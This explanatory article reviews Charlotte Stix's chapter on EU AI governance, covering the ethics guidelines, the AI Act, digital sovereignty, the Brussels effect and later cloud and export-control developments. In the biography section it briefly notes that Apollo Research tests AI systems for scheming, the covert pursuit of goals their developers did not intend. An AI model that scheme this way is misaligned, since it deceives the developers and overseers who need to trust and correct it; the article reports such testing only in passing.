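# Charlotte Stix on AI governance in the European Union: past, present and future

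## What is Stix's chapter, and what does it argue?

*The ghost of AI governance past, present and future* is a book chapter by the policy researcher Charlotte Stix about how the European Union (EU) governs artificial intelligence (AI). AI governance consists of the laws, guidelines, funding programmes and institutions through which governments try to shape how people build and use AI. Stix posted the chapter as a preprint in July 2021, and Oxford University Press later published it in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*.

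Stix starts from the common view that AI is a contest between the United States and China, asks where the EU fits in, and answers that it can offer a "third way". In support, Stix argues that the EU has followed a coherent course from ethics guidelines to binding law, and that it is using rules and infrastructure to depend less on foreign suppliers. The chapter ends with suggestions for governing AI well.

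### Publication history

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's binding regulation on AI, in April 2021. Stix's preprint followed about three months later, before anyone could know how the European Parliament and the national governments would change the draft. The chapter appears in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. The bookseller Schweitzer dates the e-book to April 2024, three months before the EU published the final AI Act, and Oxford University Press (2025) lists a hardback for the Indian market, dated October 2025. Stix's chapter is number 46 of 49, in the section on international politics. The neighbouring chapters cover relations between the United States and China, the balance of power and NATO.

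The preprint and the printed chapter have the same title, apart from a comma and some capital letters, but Stix may have revised the text in the years between. It is safest to treat the argument as one made in 2021, when the AI Act was a proposal with no rules for general-purpose AI models (models, such as large language models, that can perform many different tasks) and ChatGPT was more than a year from release. A reader who finds the chapter in a 2024 book could easily mistake it for an assessment of the law as passed.

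### Charlotte Stix

Stix studied philosophy in London and then worked on emerging technologies at the World Future Council, according to European Forum Alpbach's profile. In 2017 and 2018, Stix was a programme officer in the European Commission's AI and robotics unit, overseeing €18 million in projects and contributing to the EU-wide AI strategy, according to DigiChina's profile. Stix then took a research post at the University of Cambridge and advised Element AI, a Canadian start-up.

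Stix then became coordinator of the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), according to her INFORMATIK 2021 profile. The Commission appointed the group's 52 experts in 2018 to advise on AI ethics, policy and investment. The HLEG is best known for its ethics guidelines for "Trustworthy AI", its term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust.

Stix wrote the chapter while a doctoral researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, which lists the finished thesis, on AI governance in the EU and beyond, under April 2023. Stix now works at Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI systems for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Apollo lists Stix as Chief Governance Officer, and Stix's recent work there includes *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing AI models that companies use only internally.

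This career gave Stix a view of EU policy that few outside scholars had. Having coordinated the HLEG, Stix knows how an expert group's drafts move through consultation and what officials do with the result. But Stix is also assessing a process they helped to run. Their involvement began before the HLEG, with work at the Commission on its AI strategy, an early step in the history the chapter describes.

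Stix has been open about the role. A draft table of contents for the handbook describes Stix as the HLEG's coordinator. In a footnote to *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2021), Stix reports holding the post while writing that paper, and states that the paper neither reveals confidential information nor uses information obtained through the work. This protects the Commission's confidences, but it also means that the paper's claims have to rest on public documents that anyone can check.

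The same paper gives some idea of how the role might bias a judgement. Stix credits the HLEG's guidelines with "a significant policy impact" and reports that they shaped both the political agenda of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the first plans for an AI law. Stix then lists the main complaints against the guidelines: that industry had too much influence over them, that they blurred the "red lines" AI should never cross, and that they had no governance structure behind them. Stix chose not to say whether these complaints are right, which is defensible in a paper about procedure, but few people were better placed to answer them.

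### Who does what in the EU

The European Commission is the EU's executive. In nearly all fields it alone can propose EU laws, and it also publishes strategies, runs funding programmes and checks that member states apply the rules. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the European Union, made up of national ministers, decide whether a proposal becomes law. For most laws the two must agree on the same text, and they usually change the proposal a good deal.

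The member states, 27 today and 28 before the United Kingdom left in 2020, then do much of the enforcing. They also keep their own AI strategies and research budgets, which is why coordination takes up so much space in EU documents. Their heads of state and government meet as the European Council, which sets broad priorities and passes no laws. It was this body that called for a European approach to AI, to which the Commission responded with its 2018 strategy. (The Council of Europe, despite the name, is a separate human rights organisation with members outside the EU.)

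These bodies often disagree. Stix (2021) points out in *Foundations for the Future* that the Parliament called for a European AI agency in 2017 and again in 2019. The Commission's 2021 proposal nevertheless did not provide for a single supervisory agency. Any claim about "the EU's approach" therefore needs checking to see which body's approach it describes.

The documents differ as much as the institutions do. Of a declaration, a white paper and a regulation, only the regulation can impose a legal duty on a company, but a newcomer can easily read all three as versions of the same thing.

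| Document | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament resolution | European Parliament | None; can ask the Commission to propose a law | Civil law rules on robotics, 2017 |
| Declaration | The governments that sign it | None; a political promise | Declaration of Cooperation on AI, 2018 |
| Communication | Commission | None; sets out policy and planned steps | AI strategy, April 2018 |
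| Expert guidelines | An advisory group | None; the experts' own opinion | HLEG ethics guidelines, 2019 |
| White paper | Commission | None; puts options for action up for comment | White Paper on AI, 2020 |
| Directive | Parliament and Council | Binds member states to a result, which they write into national law | Data Protection Directive, 1995 |
| Regulation | Usually Parliament and Council | Applies directly in every member state | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since 2018 |

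The European Commission sometimes issues several kinds of document at once. Its April 2021 AI package contained a communication, a revised version of the Coordinated Plan (a 2018 agreement with member states to align AI strategies and spending) and the proposal for the AI Act. Only the proposal could become binding, and that took more than three years.

Most of the documents in the table are soft law, which steers conduct without binding anyone. *Foundations for the Future* uses a similar term, "soft governance", for "non-binding rules". These documents still matter. Stix (2021), in *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem*, an overview first written in 2019, calls the 2018 declaration a serious demonstration of intent despite its lack of force. Soft law is also quick to produce, and it lets governments agree on a vocabulary before they have to agree on penalties.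 But a government that signs a declaration and then does nothing has broken no law. When Stix wrote the chapter, the EU's AI-specific policy consisted mostly of soft law, plus one proposal.

### The argument

The chapter surveys EU policy and makes an argument about it. Stix goes through official documents in order and interprets what they add up to, without running an experiment or building a dataset. The strength of such a survey depends heavily on what the author includes, because leaving out the efforts that led nowhere can make almost any history look purposeful. Readers can compare the chapter with other surveys of the same subject, such as the handbook chapter *Artificial intelligence in the European Union*, in which Ulnicane (2022) opens by asking what is new in the EU's AI policy and what continues older policy.

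Stix opens by claiming that the EU has a coherent and comprehensive approach to AI, in which a series of policy documents leads up to regulation. *Actionable Principles* gives the clearest account of how a non-binding text can become law. The HLEG's experts set out seven requirements for Trustworthy AI in their guidelines. In 2020 the Commission used those requirements as the basis for the legal duties it planned to place on high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses that the law would permit only under certain conditions.

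*Foundations for the Future* adds a more general mechanism, path dependence, in which early choices narrow later ones. Stix argues there that institutions are hard to change once they exist, and that governments facing sudden change often reuse existing texts because that is quicker than writing new ones. This makes it easier to believe that the guidelines mattered. It also makes the word "coherent" harder to justify, because if each group of drafters simply borrowed from the last, the result would look much like a strategy in hindsight even if nobody had planned it.

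*Actionable Principles* suggests testing whether earlier principles shaped later policy by looking for texts that cite a specific part of those principles, or for policy actions that build on their recommendations. Early documents that already named legislation as the goal would be stronger evidence, since they would suggest a plan. Shared slogans are much weaker evidence. Bryson (2024), in *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, observes that nearly all regulatory documents on AI now mention human-centred technology, so finding "human-centric" in two EU texts hardly shows that one led to the other. Evidence against coherence would include recommendations that the Commission dropped without explanation, EU bodies pursuing conflicting policies, or a later change of course, such as the "partial regulatory rollback" in favour of innovation that Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes. A change in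 2025 does not disprove a claim about the years up to 2021, but it weakens the idea that the EU was following a settled plan.

The next part of the chapter covers digital sovereignty, the EU's ability to set its own rules for digital technology and avoid dependence on foreign suppliers. Stix traces the EU's pursuit of it through regulation and infrastructure, including cloud services, computing power and foreign investment in European firms. To show that these efforts are working, the EU would need evidence, beyond announced budgets, that companies based elsewhere change their products to comply with its rules, and that European firms and public bodies can get the computing power they need without relying on a handful of foreign providers.

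Stix's earlier survey shows why the infrastructure half was always going to be harder. It reports about €6.5 billion of venture capital investment in the EU in 2016, against €39.4 billion in the United States. It also lists promising European companies that foreign buyers had taken over, including the chip designer ARM, bought by SoftBank of Japan, and the robot maker KUKA, bought by Midea of China. In the survey, Stix expressly declines to judge whether the EU's programmes would be enough to make it a leader in AI. The two halves are also in tension, since strict rules raise costs for the small European firms that are supposed to reduce the dependence, as well as for their foreign competitors.

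The last part offers considerations for good AI governance in the EU. An AI-generated summary of Stix's chapter in an online bibliography lists large joint AI projects, standardisation and EU agencies for AI among its topics for the future. *Foundations for the Future*, from the same year, discusses what a European AI agency might do. Such advice can't be true or false in the way a claim about past policy can, but it can turn out well or badly. It would be supported if the EU built something close to what Stix recommended and it had the staff and technical skill to supervise AI companies. It would be undermined if the new bodies did little in practice, or if the recommendations had not anticipated the problems that came to matter most.

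## How did the EU move from ethics guidelines to a law, and was the path coherent?

The European Parliament first called for legislation on robots in February 2017, and the Commission proposed the AI Act a little over four years later, in April 2021. Stix treats the documents of those years as one coherent approach leading up to regulation. The later documents do reuse much from the earlier ones, but the EU also changed its position at several points.

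### Robots, ethics and a strategy

Parliament's 2017 resolution was about civil law, mainly who should pay when a robot causes damage. It also asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots a special legal status as "electronic persons". Neither idea went into the AI Act, which leaves liability to other laws. But the resolution formally requested legislation, three years before the Commission outlined any. The EU already had some relevant law. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), an overview of initiatives around the world, points to the GDPR's articles on automated decisions and on people's right to object to the use of their data.

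In March 2018, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which independently advises the Commission's president, published a statement on AI and robotics that proposed ethical principles based on European values. According to Stix's survey, it also suggested that people might need new rights, such as a right to meaningful human contact and a right not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". The AI Act contains neither right, although its bans on manipulation and social scoring partly overlap with them. The statement had more influence on the HLEG than on the Act. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven who coordinated the HLEG before Stix did, recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that a member of the ethics group presented the statement at the HLEG's first meeting that June.

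In April 2018, national governments promised in the Declaration of Cooperation to work together on AI, and the Commission published its AI strategy about two weeks later. The strategy aimed to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure an adequate "ethical and legal framework".

"Legal" did not yet mean a new law. Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, write that the Commission was resisting calls for legislation at the time. The GDPR was about to take effect, and officials could hardly call it outdated already. Companies were also warning that regulation would push Europe further behind. The Commission therefore turned to experts for voluntary guidelines. It had published the call for members of the expert group, including the group's mandate, on 9 March 2018, several weeks before the strategy.

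The Coordinated Plan of December 2018 involved the member states and their funding, and contained about 70 actions for the Commission and national governments. In a slide presentation, Stix (2020) gives the funding target as €20 billion in public and private investment by 2020. Stix also identifies "ethics by design" as the plan's key principle, meaning that developers should consider ethics from the start. The Commission intended to update the plan every year, but the revised version came more than two years later.

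### What the HLEG meant by Trustworthy AI

The HLEG published a first draft of its guidelines in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. Some disagreements had no obvious compromise. Smuha reports that commenters and experts were each divided over whether the guidelines should discuss artificial general intelligence and machines as moral agents.

The definition of Trustworthy AI changed between the draft ethics guidelines and the final version of April 2019. According to Stix (2022), in *Artificial intelligence by any other name*, the draft said that AI should have an ethical purpose, which included respect for rights and regulation, and should be technically robust. The final version made lawfulness a separate part and extended robustness to cover a system's effects on society as well as its technical reliability. However, the experts gave advice only on ethics and robustness,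 and left lawfulness to existing law and whatever the EU might add.

The guidelines become more concrete as they go on. They begin with four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derive seven requirements from them. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the requirements roughly as follows:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions and keep proper control over the system.
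- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance:** developers protect personal data and check the quality of the data they use.
- **Transparency:** people know they are dealing with AI, and can get an explanation of what it does.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** developers avoid unfair bias and make systems accessible to everyone.
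- **Societal and environmental well-being:** AI benefits everyone, including future generations, and is environmentally friendly.
- **Accountability:** someone is responsible for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people who suffer harm can seek redress.

An assessment list turns each requirement into questions for developers. Companies and other organisations tested it from June to December 2019, and the HLEG published the final version, a self-assessment checklist, in July 2020.

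Stix later questioned the term "trustworthy AI", arguing in the 2022 paper that it mixes up several ideas, including whether a system deserves trust and whether people happen to trust it. Passengers, for example, rely on an aeroplane because engineers have tested it, but any trust they have is in those engineers and the institutions behind them. Stix also warns that companies could use the label as marketing, since no law controls who may use it. The seven requirements are much more specific than the label, so it matters which of the two made it into the AI Act.

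In June 2019 the HLEG published a second report, its policy and investment recommendations, which attracted much less attention than the guidelines. In it the experts asked for legal rules that depended on the level of risk, and a precautionary approach to AI with "unacceptable" risks. They wanted the public sector to be required to follow the guidelines. For companies, they asked the Commission to consider mandatory assessments, traceability, oversight before release and effective redress. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become the Commission's president, promised legislation on AI.

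### From White Paper to risk tiers

The Commission outlined that legislation in its White Paper of February 2020, five months before the HLEG finished its assessment list. The White Paper divided AI systems into high-risk and everything else, and proposed legal duties for the high-risk ones, drawing on the seven requirements. It also suggested requiring providers to show that a system met the rules before selling it, as makers of toys and medical devices already do. It left out the HLEG's separate category of unacceptable risk.

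That category returned in the April 2021 proposal, which sorted systems into four tiers, mostly by what people would use them for and much less by their technology.

| Tier | What the 2021 proposal required | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A ban | Social scoring by public authorities; manipulation that causes harm; live facial recognition by police in public places, with three exceptions |
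| High risk | Risk management, good data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, checked before sale | Software that ranks job applicants, grades exams or decides on credit |
| Transparency risk | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes |
| Everything else | No new duties, though companies could adopt codes of conduct | Spam filters, most video games |

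A high-risk system could be a safety component in a product the EU already regulated, such as a lift, or fall under one of eight listed areas, including policing, migration, education and employment. For most systems in the listed areas, the provider would do the checking itself, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, the label also found on toys and electrical goods.

The final Act keeps this structure and adds a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI models. Parliament secured further bans, for example on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Council secured an exemption for providers of systems on the high-risk list. They can avoid most of the duties if they decide that their system poses no significant risk, record their reasons and register the system.

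The revised Coordinated Plan, published alongside the proposal, urged member states to speed up investment and carry out their existing strategies. This suggests that the first plan's 70 actions had not been enough.

### Two requirements, followed into the law

Of the requirements in the ethics guidelines, human oversight carried over best into the law. The HLEG described three forms. A person can approve each decision ("human-in-the-loop"), monitor the system and step in when necessary ("human-on-the-loop"), or decide whether and when to use it at all ("human-in-command").

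Article 14 of the 2021 proposal required providers to design high-risk systems so that people could oversee them effectively while they were running. The overseer had to be able to interpret the output, watch for the tendency to rely on machines too much, override a result, and stop the system with a button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, nobody could act on a match until two people had confirmed it.

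Article 14 of the 2024 Act has nearly the same content, but some requirements are weaker. The 2021 text would have required overseers to "fully understand" what a system can and cannot do, while the final text requires only that they "properly understand" it. Lawmakers also allowed exceptions to the two-person rule in policing, migration and border control. But they strengthened oversight in Article 26, which obliges organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The HLEG's idea is still recognisable five years later, and breaches now carry penalties.

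Societal and environmental well-being did much worse. None of the 2021 proposal's binding requirements for high-risk systems matched it. It appears mainly in Article 69, under which the Commission would encourage voluntary codes of conduct on matters such as environmental sustainability. In June 2023 Parliament proposed an article that would have obliged everyone covered by the Act to make "best efforts" to follow general principles, including social and environmental well-being, but the article did not survive the final negotiations. The 2024 Act lists all seven of the HLEG's principles in recital 27, part of the introductory text, and describes them as non-binding.

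A few firmer provisions did become law. The Commission must ask the standards bodies for work on reducing energy use, developers of general-purpose models must document their energy consumption, and providers must report incidents that cause serious environmental harm. But a company can still sell a high-risk system in the EU without assessing its effects on society or the climate. Articles 9 to 15 deal with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, categories that don't easily cover risks to democracy or future generations.

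### Was it a plan?

The path looks most coherent in the content of the rules. In the 2022 paper, Stix observes that the legal duties in the proposal "closely match" the seven requirements, and for most of them this is right. Article 10 covers data quality and bias, Article 13 transparency, Article 14 oversight, and Article 15 accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Recital 27 also names the guidelines, which meets the test Stix set in *Actionable Principles* of whether policy texts refer to a specific part of the earlier principles. The HLEG never treated its guidelines as a replacement for law. Stix notes in the same paper that they list regulation, certification and standards among the ways to achieve Trustworthy AI.

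It is harder to show that anyone planned the route. In 2018 the Commission promised to examine whether existing law was adequate, but it chose voluntary guidelines while resisting a new law. The experts recommended banning unacceptable uses in 2019, and the Commission left the idea out in 2020 before adopting it in 2021. The HLEG included fundamental rights impact assessments under its first requirement and recommended them again in June 2019, but the Commission's proposal omitted them and Parliament put them back in 2023. The final Act requires them mainly from public bodies and from private companies that provide public services. If the path was coherent, that is partly because Parliament disagreed with the Commission.

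The Act's basic structure also draws on sources other than the ethics guidelines. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2026) places Europe's product safety regime at the core of the law, and Smuha and Yeung trace that regime to reforms of 1985 and 2008, long before the EU's AI ethics guidelines. Stix's 2022 paper adds that the Act built on earlier risk-based proposals, including Germany's national AI strategy. Smuha and Yeung think nobody will ever know whether the HLEG's recommendations prompted von der Leyen's promise of a law.

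It is fair to call the development of the technical requirements after 2019 coherent, but the word is too strong for the whole period from 2017, because the policy that led to the law was meant to make one unnecessary.

### Whom did the ethics work serve?

Some critics think the guidelines mainly helped industry, by giving companies a voluntary code while lawmakers waited. About half of the HLEG's members came from industry, which gives this view some support. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, publicly called the process "ethics washing", meaning that it used ethical language to avoid real constraints. *Europe*, a handbook chapter on the EU's AI ethics strategy, makes a milder argument. It interprets the focus on ethics as partly a competitive strategy, because higher standards make a wealthy market harder to enter.

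In *Actionable Principles*, Stix accepts that the balance between industry and civil society could have been better, and suggests that the Commission could hand-pick groups such as the European Network Against Racism when an open call does not bring them in. But if companies had hoped to use the HLEG to prevent regulation, it did not help them, because the same members asked for binding rules less than three months after publishing their guidelines. The critics have a stronger case about delay, since the Commission spent 2018 and 2019 on voluntary guidance and the EU did not publish the final law until July 2024.

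### Does the law do what the guidelines asked?

Smuha and Yeung are more worried about what the law will achieve than about how the EU arrived at it. Both were involved in the process, Yeung as a member of the HLEG. They welcome the decision to make obligations mandatory, but conclude that the Act "may deliver far less than it promises", because it leaves so many important judgements to the companies it regulates.

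A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants can first decide whether its product is really high-risk. If it is, the firm identifies the dangers to applicants' rights, decides how much remaining risk is "acceptable", and certifies its own compliance. If the firm follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, its product is legally presumed to comply. Smuha and Yeung doubt that engineers on a standards committee can turn a right such as non-discrimination into a measurable test, since courts decide such cases by looking closely at the circumstances. Public authorities mostly become involved later, when they have reason to suspect a problem.

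As part of their evidence, they cite a study by Larson and Jordan, which found that over two years toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. However, recall numbers also depend on how actively regulators look for faults. Outside certification can fail as well. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone to tens of thousands of women, even though a German certifier had approved its quality system. The certifier was required to audit the company's procedures but not to inspect the implants, and the AI Act relies heavily on the same kind of check.

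These examples show that the method can fail, but not how often it will fail for AI. Smuha and Yeung expected no evidence on the Act's effectiveness before the end of 2026, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules. Their criticism also complicates Stix's claim of coherence, because self-assessment is one of the clearest continuities between the guidelines and the law, and it may be the part least worth keeping. The HLEG had also asked for effective redress and oversight before release, and the Act is much weaker on both. People can complain to an authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision, but these rights were not in the 2021 proposal and were added only during the negotiations.

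Stix judges ethics principles by a more modest standard, which is whether they can affect policy at all. *Actionable Principles* sets out three requirements for this. Drafters should first study the technology, the existing law and the political setting. Stix's cautionary example is a New York City task force on automated decisions. Critics blamed its weak recommendations partly on a lack of resources for this groundwork. Drafters should also consult widely before, during and after drafting, as the HLEG did on its draft and its assessment list. Finally, they should supply tools for applying the principles, such as tests, audits and checklists. Stix accepts that the result may look "suboptimal" from a strict ethical perspective, but argues that such compromises are often how principles get into policy.

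The two traced requirements fit this account fairly well. Human oversight had recognisable methods that lawmakers could turn into a duty, while nobody had an agreed way to measure a system's effect on society. But the difference could also come from the Act's legal basis, which is mainly the EU's power to regulate its single market, and from its treatment of AI as a product. Unlike a stop button, the health of a democracy isn't a feature of a product, so well-being might have stayed voluntary however good the HLEG's tools had been. Stix's framework can't show which explanation is right, because it draws on a single main case, which Stix chose partly because it had already influenced policy. A better test would compare the HLEG with groups that consulted just as widely and produced equally practical tools but had no effect on the law.

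## Can the EU offer a third way between the United States and China?

A "third way" for AI could mean that the EU writes rules that companies and governments elsewhere adopt, or that it builds enough computing power and AI of its own to stop relying on foreign suppliers. Stix's chapter covers both under digital sovereignty, but the EU could succeed at one and fail at the other. So far it has done better with rules, although the evidence that they spread abroad is thin. It still depends heavily on American cloud companies, much as it did in 2021.

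### Why Stix links AI rules to sovereignty

In the earlier survey, Stix observed that the EU had built its vision around "ethical AI", which could distinguish it from the United States and China, and suggested that this might become a competitive advantage if the EU moved quickly. The chapter's abstract places the trustworthiness of AI systems under digital sovereignty, alongside cloud services, computing power and foreign investment.

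The idea had political backing at the time. Von der Leyen had told the European Parliament that the goal was "technological sovereignty in some critical technology areas", as the Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty in practice* recounts. The Commission returned to the theme in its 2021 "Digital Compass", a set of targets for 2030.

Rules and infrastructure are connected because a regulator has less freedom when the public can't do without the company it regulates. If most European hospitals ran on one American firm's servers, an authority could fine the firm but could hardly order it to shut down. The firm would also have to obey American law, including orders to hand over data.

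Trustworthiness fits less well with digital sovereignty. European firms might gain customers by being the first to meet high standards, but an American model can meet every requirement in the AI Act and leave Europe just as dependent on it. The Commission now treats the two separately. The memorandum for its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) states that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". Henriquez and Celeste, in *EU AI Policies and The Prize of Digital Sovereignty*, also find the relationship far from obvious. They add that strict requirements can look like trade barriers, which is awkward for a union that wants to be "as open as possible and as autonomous as necessary".

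### What the EU had in 2021

In the abstract, Stix names no programmes under the four topics. The main instrument for trustworthiness was the proposed AI Act, and for cloud services it was GAIA-X, which the German and French governments presented in 2020. In *Europe's Quest for Digital Sovereignty*, Autolitano and Pawlowska (2021) connect GAIA-X to the wish for alternatives to the foreign companies that dominate the EU market. The pandemic had made dependence on these companies more visible, as people worked, shopped and studied online.

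GAIA-X's members write common technical rules and labels for cloud services, so that a customer can combine services from several smaller providers and move data between them. GAIA-X does not run a cloud service itself. In theory, the rules let European firms jointly offer services that none of them could offer alone. But Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei joined GAIA-X too, and common rules do not make a small provider as cheap as a large one. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) considered Europe's gap in cloud computing even more striking than its gap in AI, and urged Europe to make its cloud services cheaper and more reliable. The AI Now Institute's *European Digital Independence Building the EuroStack* (2024) described GAIA-X's success as limited.

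Since 2018, the EU, national governments and industry have bought supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. According to Stix's survey, European researchers often had to process their data abroad, possibly on worse terms. EuroHPC started with around €1 billion, including €486 million from the EU. It hoped to acquire "exascale" machines, which perform a billion billion calculations per second, around 2022 or 2023. These would use competitive European technology and rank among the top three in the world. Even if everything had gone to plan, EuroHPC could not have replaced a commercial cloud, because a company with customers online needs servers that respond at any hour and cannot apply for supercomputer time and wait for results, as scientists can.

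The fourth instrument was the EU's regulation on screening foreign investment, which took full effect in October 2020. When a member state reviews a foreign takeover for risks to security or public order, it has to inform the Commission and the other member states, which can comment. AI, robotics and semiconductors are among the technologies they may consider. However, the member state makes the final decision, and in 2021 the EU did not even require every country to have a screening system. (Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal to require one in December 2025.)

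Screening would have changed little about the takeovers in Stix's survey. Germany could still have approved the sale of the robot maker KUKA. ARM and the start-up Magic Pony Technology, which Twitter bought, were British, so the EU would have no say over them today. Screening also doesn't stop foreign AI companies from hiring European researchers, many of whom, Stix notes, work for such companies without leaving Europe.

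### Do EU rules spread abroad?

The case for leading through rules rests on the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond its borders because firms or governments elsewhere adopt them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term in 2012. Suppose that an American company sells software for grading exams. The effect would work roughly like this:

1. The EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy consumers, so the company wants to keep selling there.
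2. The AI Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, so the company can't avoid it by moving its offices.
3. The EU's rules are stricter than the ones at home, and European authorities have the staff and powers to enforce them.
4. Maintaining two versions of the software costs more than maintaining one, so the company sells the European version everywhere.
5. Having paid to comply, the company asks its own government for similar rules, so that its domestic competitors have to pay as well.

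Scholars speak of a "de facto" Brussels effect when companies change their products worldwide, and a "de jure" effect when other governments pass similar laws. Governments can also copy an EU law without any company asking them to.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, argued early on that both would happen for parts of the AI Act. They thought a de facto effect especially likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. This is plausible, because the rules for those systems cover early work such as choosing training data, which is expensive to do twice. They expected a much weaker effect among Chinese companies, because most of the dominant ones do not operate outside China, and those that do tend to have separate products already, as ByteDance does with TikTok. China might also adopt stricter AI rules of its own.

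Dempsey, McBride and colleagues are more confident in *Transnational Digital Governance and Its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the same Oxford handbook as Stix's. They call the EU's approach "arguably the most successful" so far and argue that the Brussels effect gives it a much broader global impact.

There are good reasons to be more doubtful now. The fourth step is the weakest for AI, because a software company can switch off a feature for European users far more easily than a carmaker can redesign an engine. It can also decide not to launch in Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU a model that handled both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation. The Digital Omnibus on AI has also postponed the high-risk rules, so nobody has been able to observe the effect where Siegmann and Anderljung thought it most likely.

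That delay may also make the law less attractive to copy. The Carnegie Endowment warned that the EU's partial rollback had wide implications for its role in setting global norms. The EU can't easily persuade other governments to adopt rules that it is relaxing itself. Some have still passed comparable laws. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places duties on "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's high-risk one, though the resemblance doesn't prove that the EU's law influenced it. A similar Canadian bill died in January 2025.

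The EU can make foreign companies follow its rules when they sell in Europe, which is more than most governments have managed. But it remains unproven that the rest of the world will follow the EU's lead.

### Cloud and computing power since 2021

The record on capacity is easier to measure. According to the European Commission, EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered since. Much of the decline had probably happened by the time Stix posted the chapter. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the market. The market has grown a lot, so European providers have had to expand quickly just to keep their 15%. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* reports more broadly that Europe relies on foreign countries for over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure.

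EuroHPC has achieved more. Its JUPITER computer in Germany, which opened in September 2025, is Europe's first exascale machine. It arrived two or three years late, but its rank of fourth in the world that year was close to the original goal. However, most of its computing power comes from about 24,000 chips made by the American company Nvidia, so it did not fulfil the hope of relying on European technology.

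The EU now plans to build several "AI gigafactories", data centres for training very large models, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Elon Musk's company xAI already had a cluster of that size in 2024. The gigafactories would give European researchers and companies much better access to computing power, but they would not be enough on their own for Europe to catch up with the leading American firms.

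### The 2026 Technological Sovereignty Package

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a much larger effort. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) calls it "a major shift in the EU's approach to technology". The package contains two bills, the Cloud and AI Development Act and the Chips Act 2.0, as well as a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for digital technology and AI in the energy sector. The first Chips Act aimed to give the EU 20% of world chip production by 2030, and RUSI attributes the second to the shortcomings of the first.

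The cloud bill would simplify the rules for building data centres, with the aim of tripling the EU's capacity in five to seven years, or growth of about 17 to 25% a year. It would fund research into energy-efficient computing and the most advanced AI models. It would also create four levels of assurance for cloud services, based on how well each service protects customers from foreign control. Member states would have to decide which public services need which level, and public bodies could favour bids that add value in the EU.

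The sums attached to the package include €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €120 billion more for semiconductors and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories. But Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that most of these are targets for money to be mobilised, not budgets the EU has already approved. Tripling capacity would not necessarily reduce dependence either, because American companies could build and own many of the new data centres.

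Critics disagree about whether the cloud bill goes too far or not far enough. Irion (2026), writing with Zuzanna Warso in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expects it to preserve the status quo. They argue that the bill treats dependence as a problem of information security, and that its "public order" test leaves out part of what public bodies do. The International Center for Law & Economics, by contrast, thinks the bill's top levels focus too much on a provider's nationality, and would prefer technical safeguards such as encryption keys that only the customer holds. It thinks Europe needs more computing capacity on its own soil and under its own law, whether or not the owner is European.

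The European Parliament's November briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several EU stakeholders support the bill, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Parliament and the Council had not yet passed it, though lawmakers were pressing for less dependence on foreign cloud providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026).

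### When Washington cut off access

Nine days after the Commission presented its package, the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or transferring them to any foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Martin's *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting access to both models.

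This confirmed an old fear for many European politicians. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that Washington had in effect used what some had called a "kill switch". The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those that lost access. The EU had to negotiate with the White House to get it back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). By the end of June the Commerce Department had authorised release to specific trusted partners.

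The episode supports Stix's decision to treat infrastructure as part of AI governance. The AI Act sets conditions for selling a model in Europe but can't oblige anyone to sell one, and the Brussels effect only works on companies that want to be in the European market and are free to enter it. The order covered the models themselves and the nationality of their users, so a European cloud would not have solved the problem either. The EU would have needed a comparable European model, or one it could download and run without the developer's permission.

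### Does the EU have tools other than regulation?

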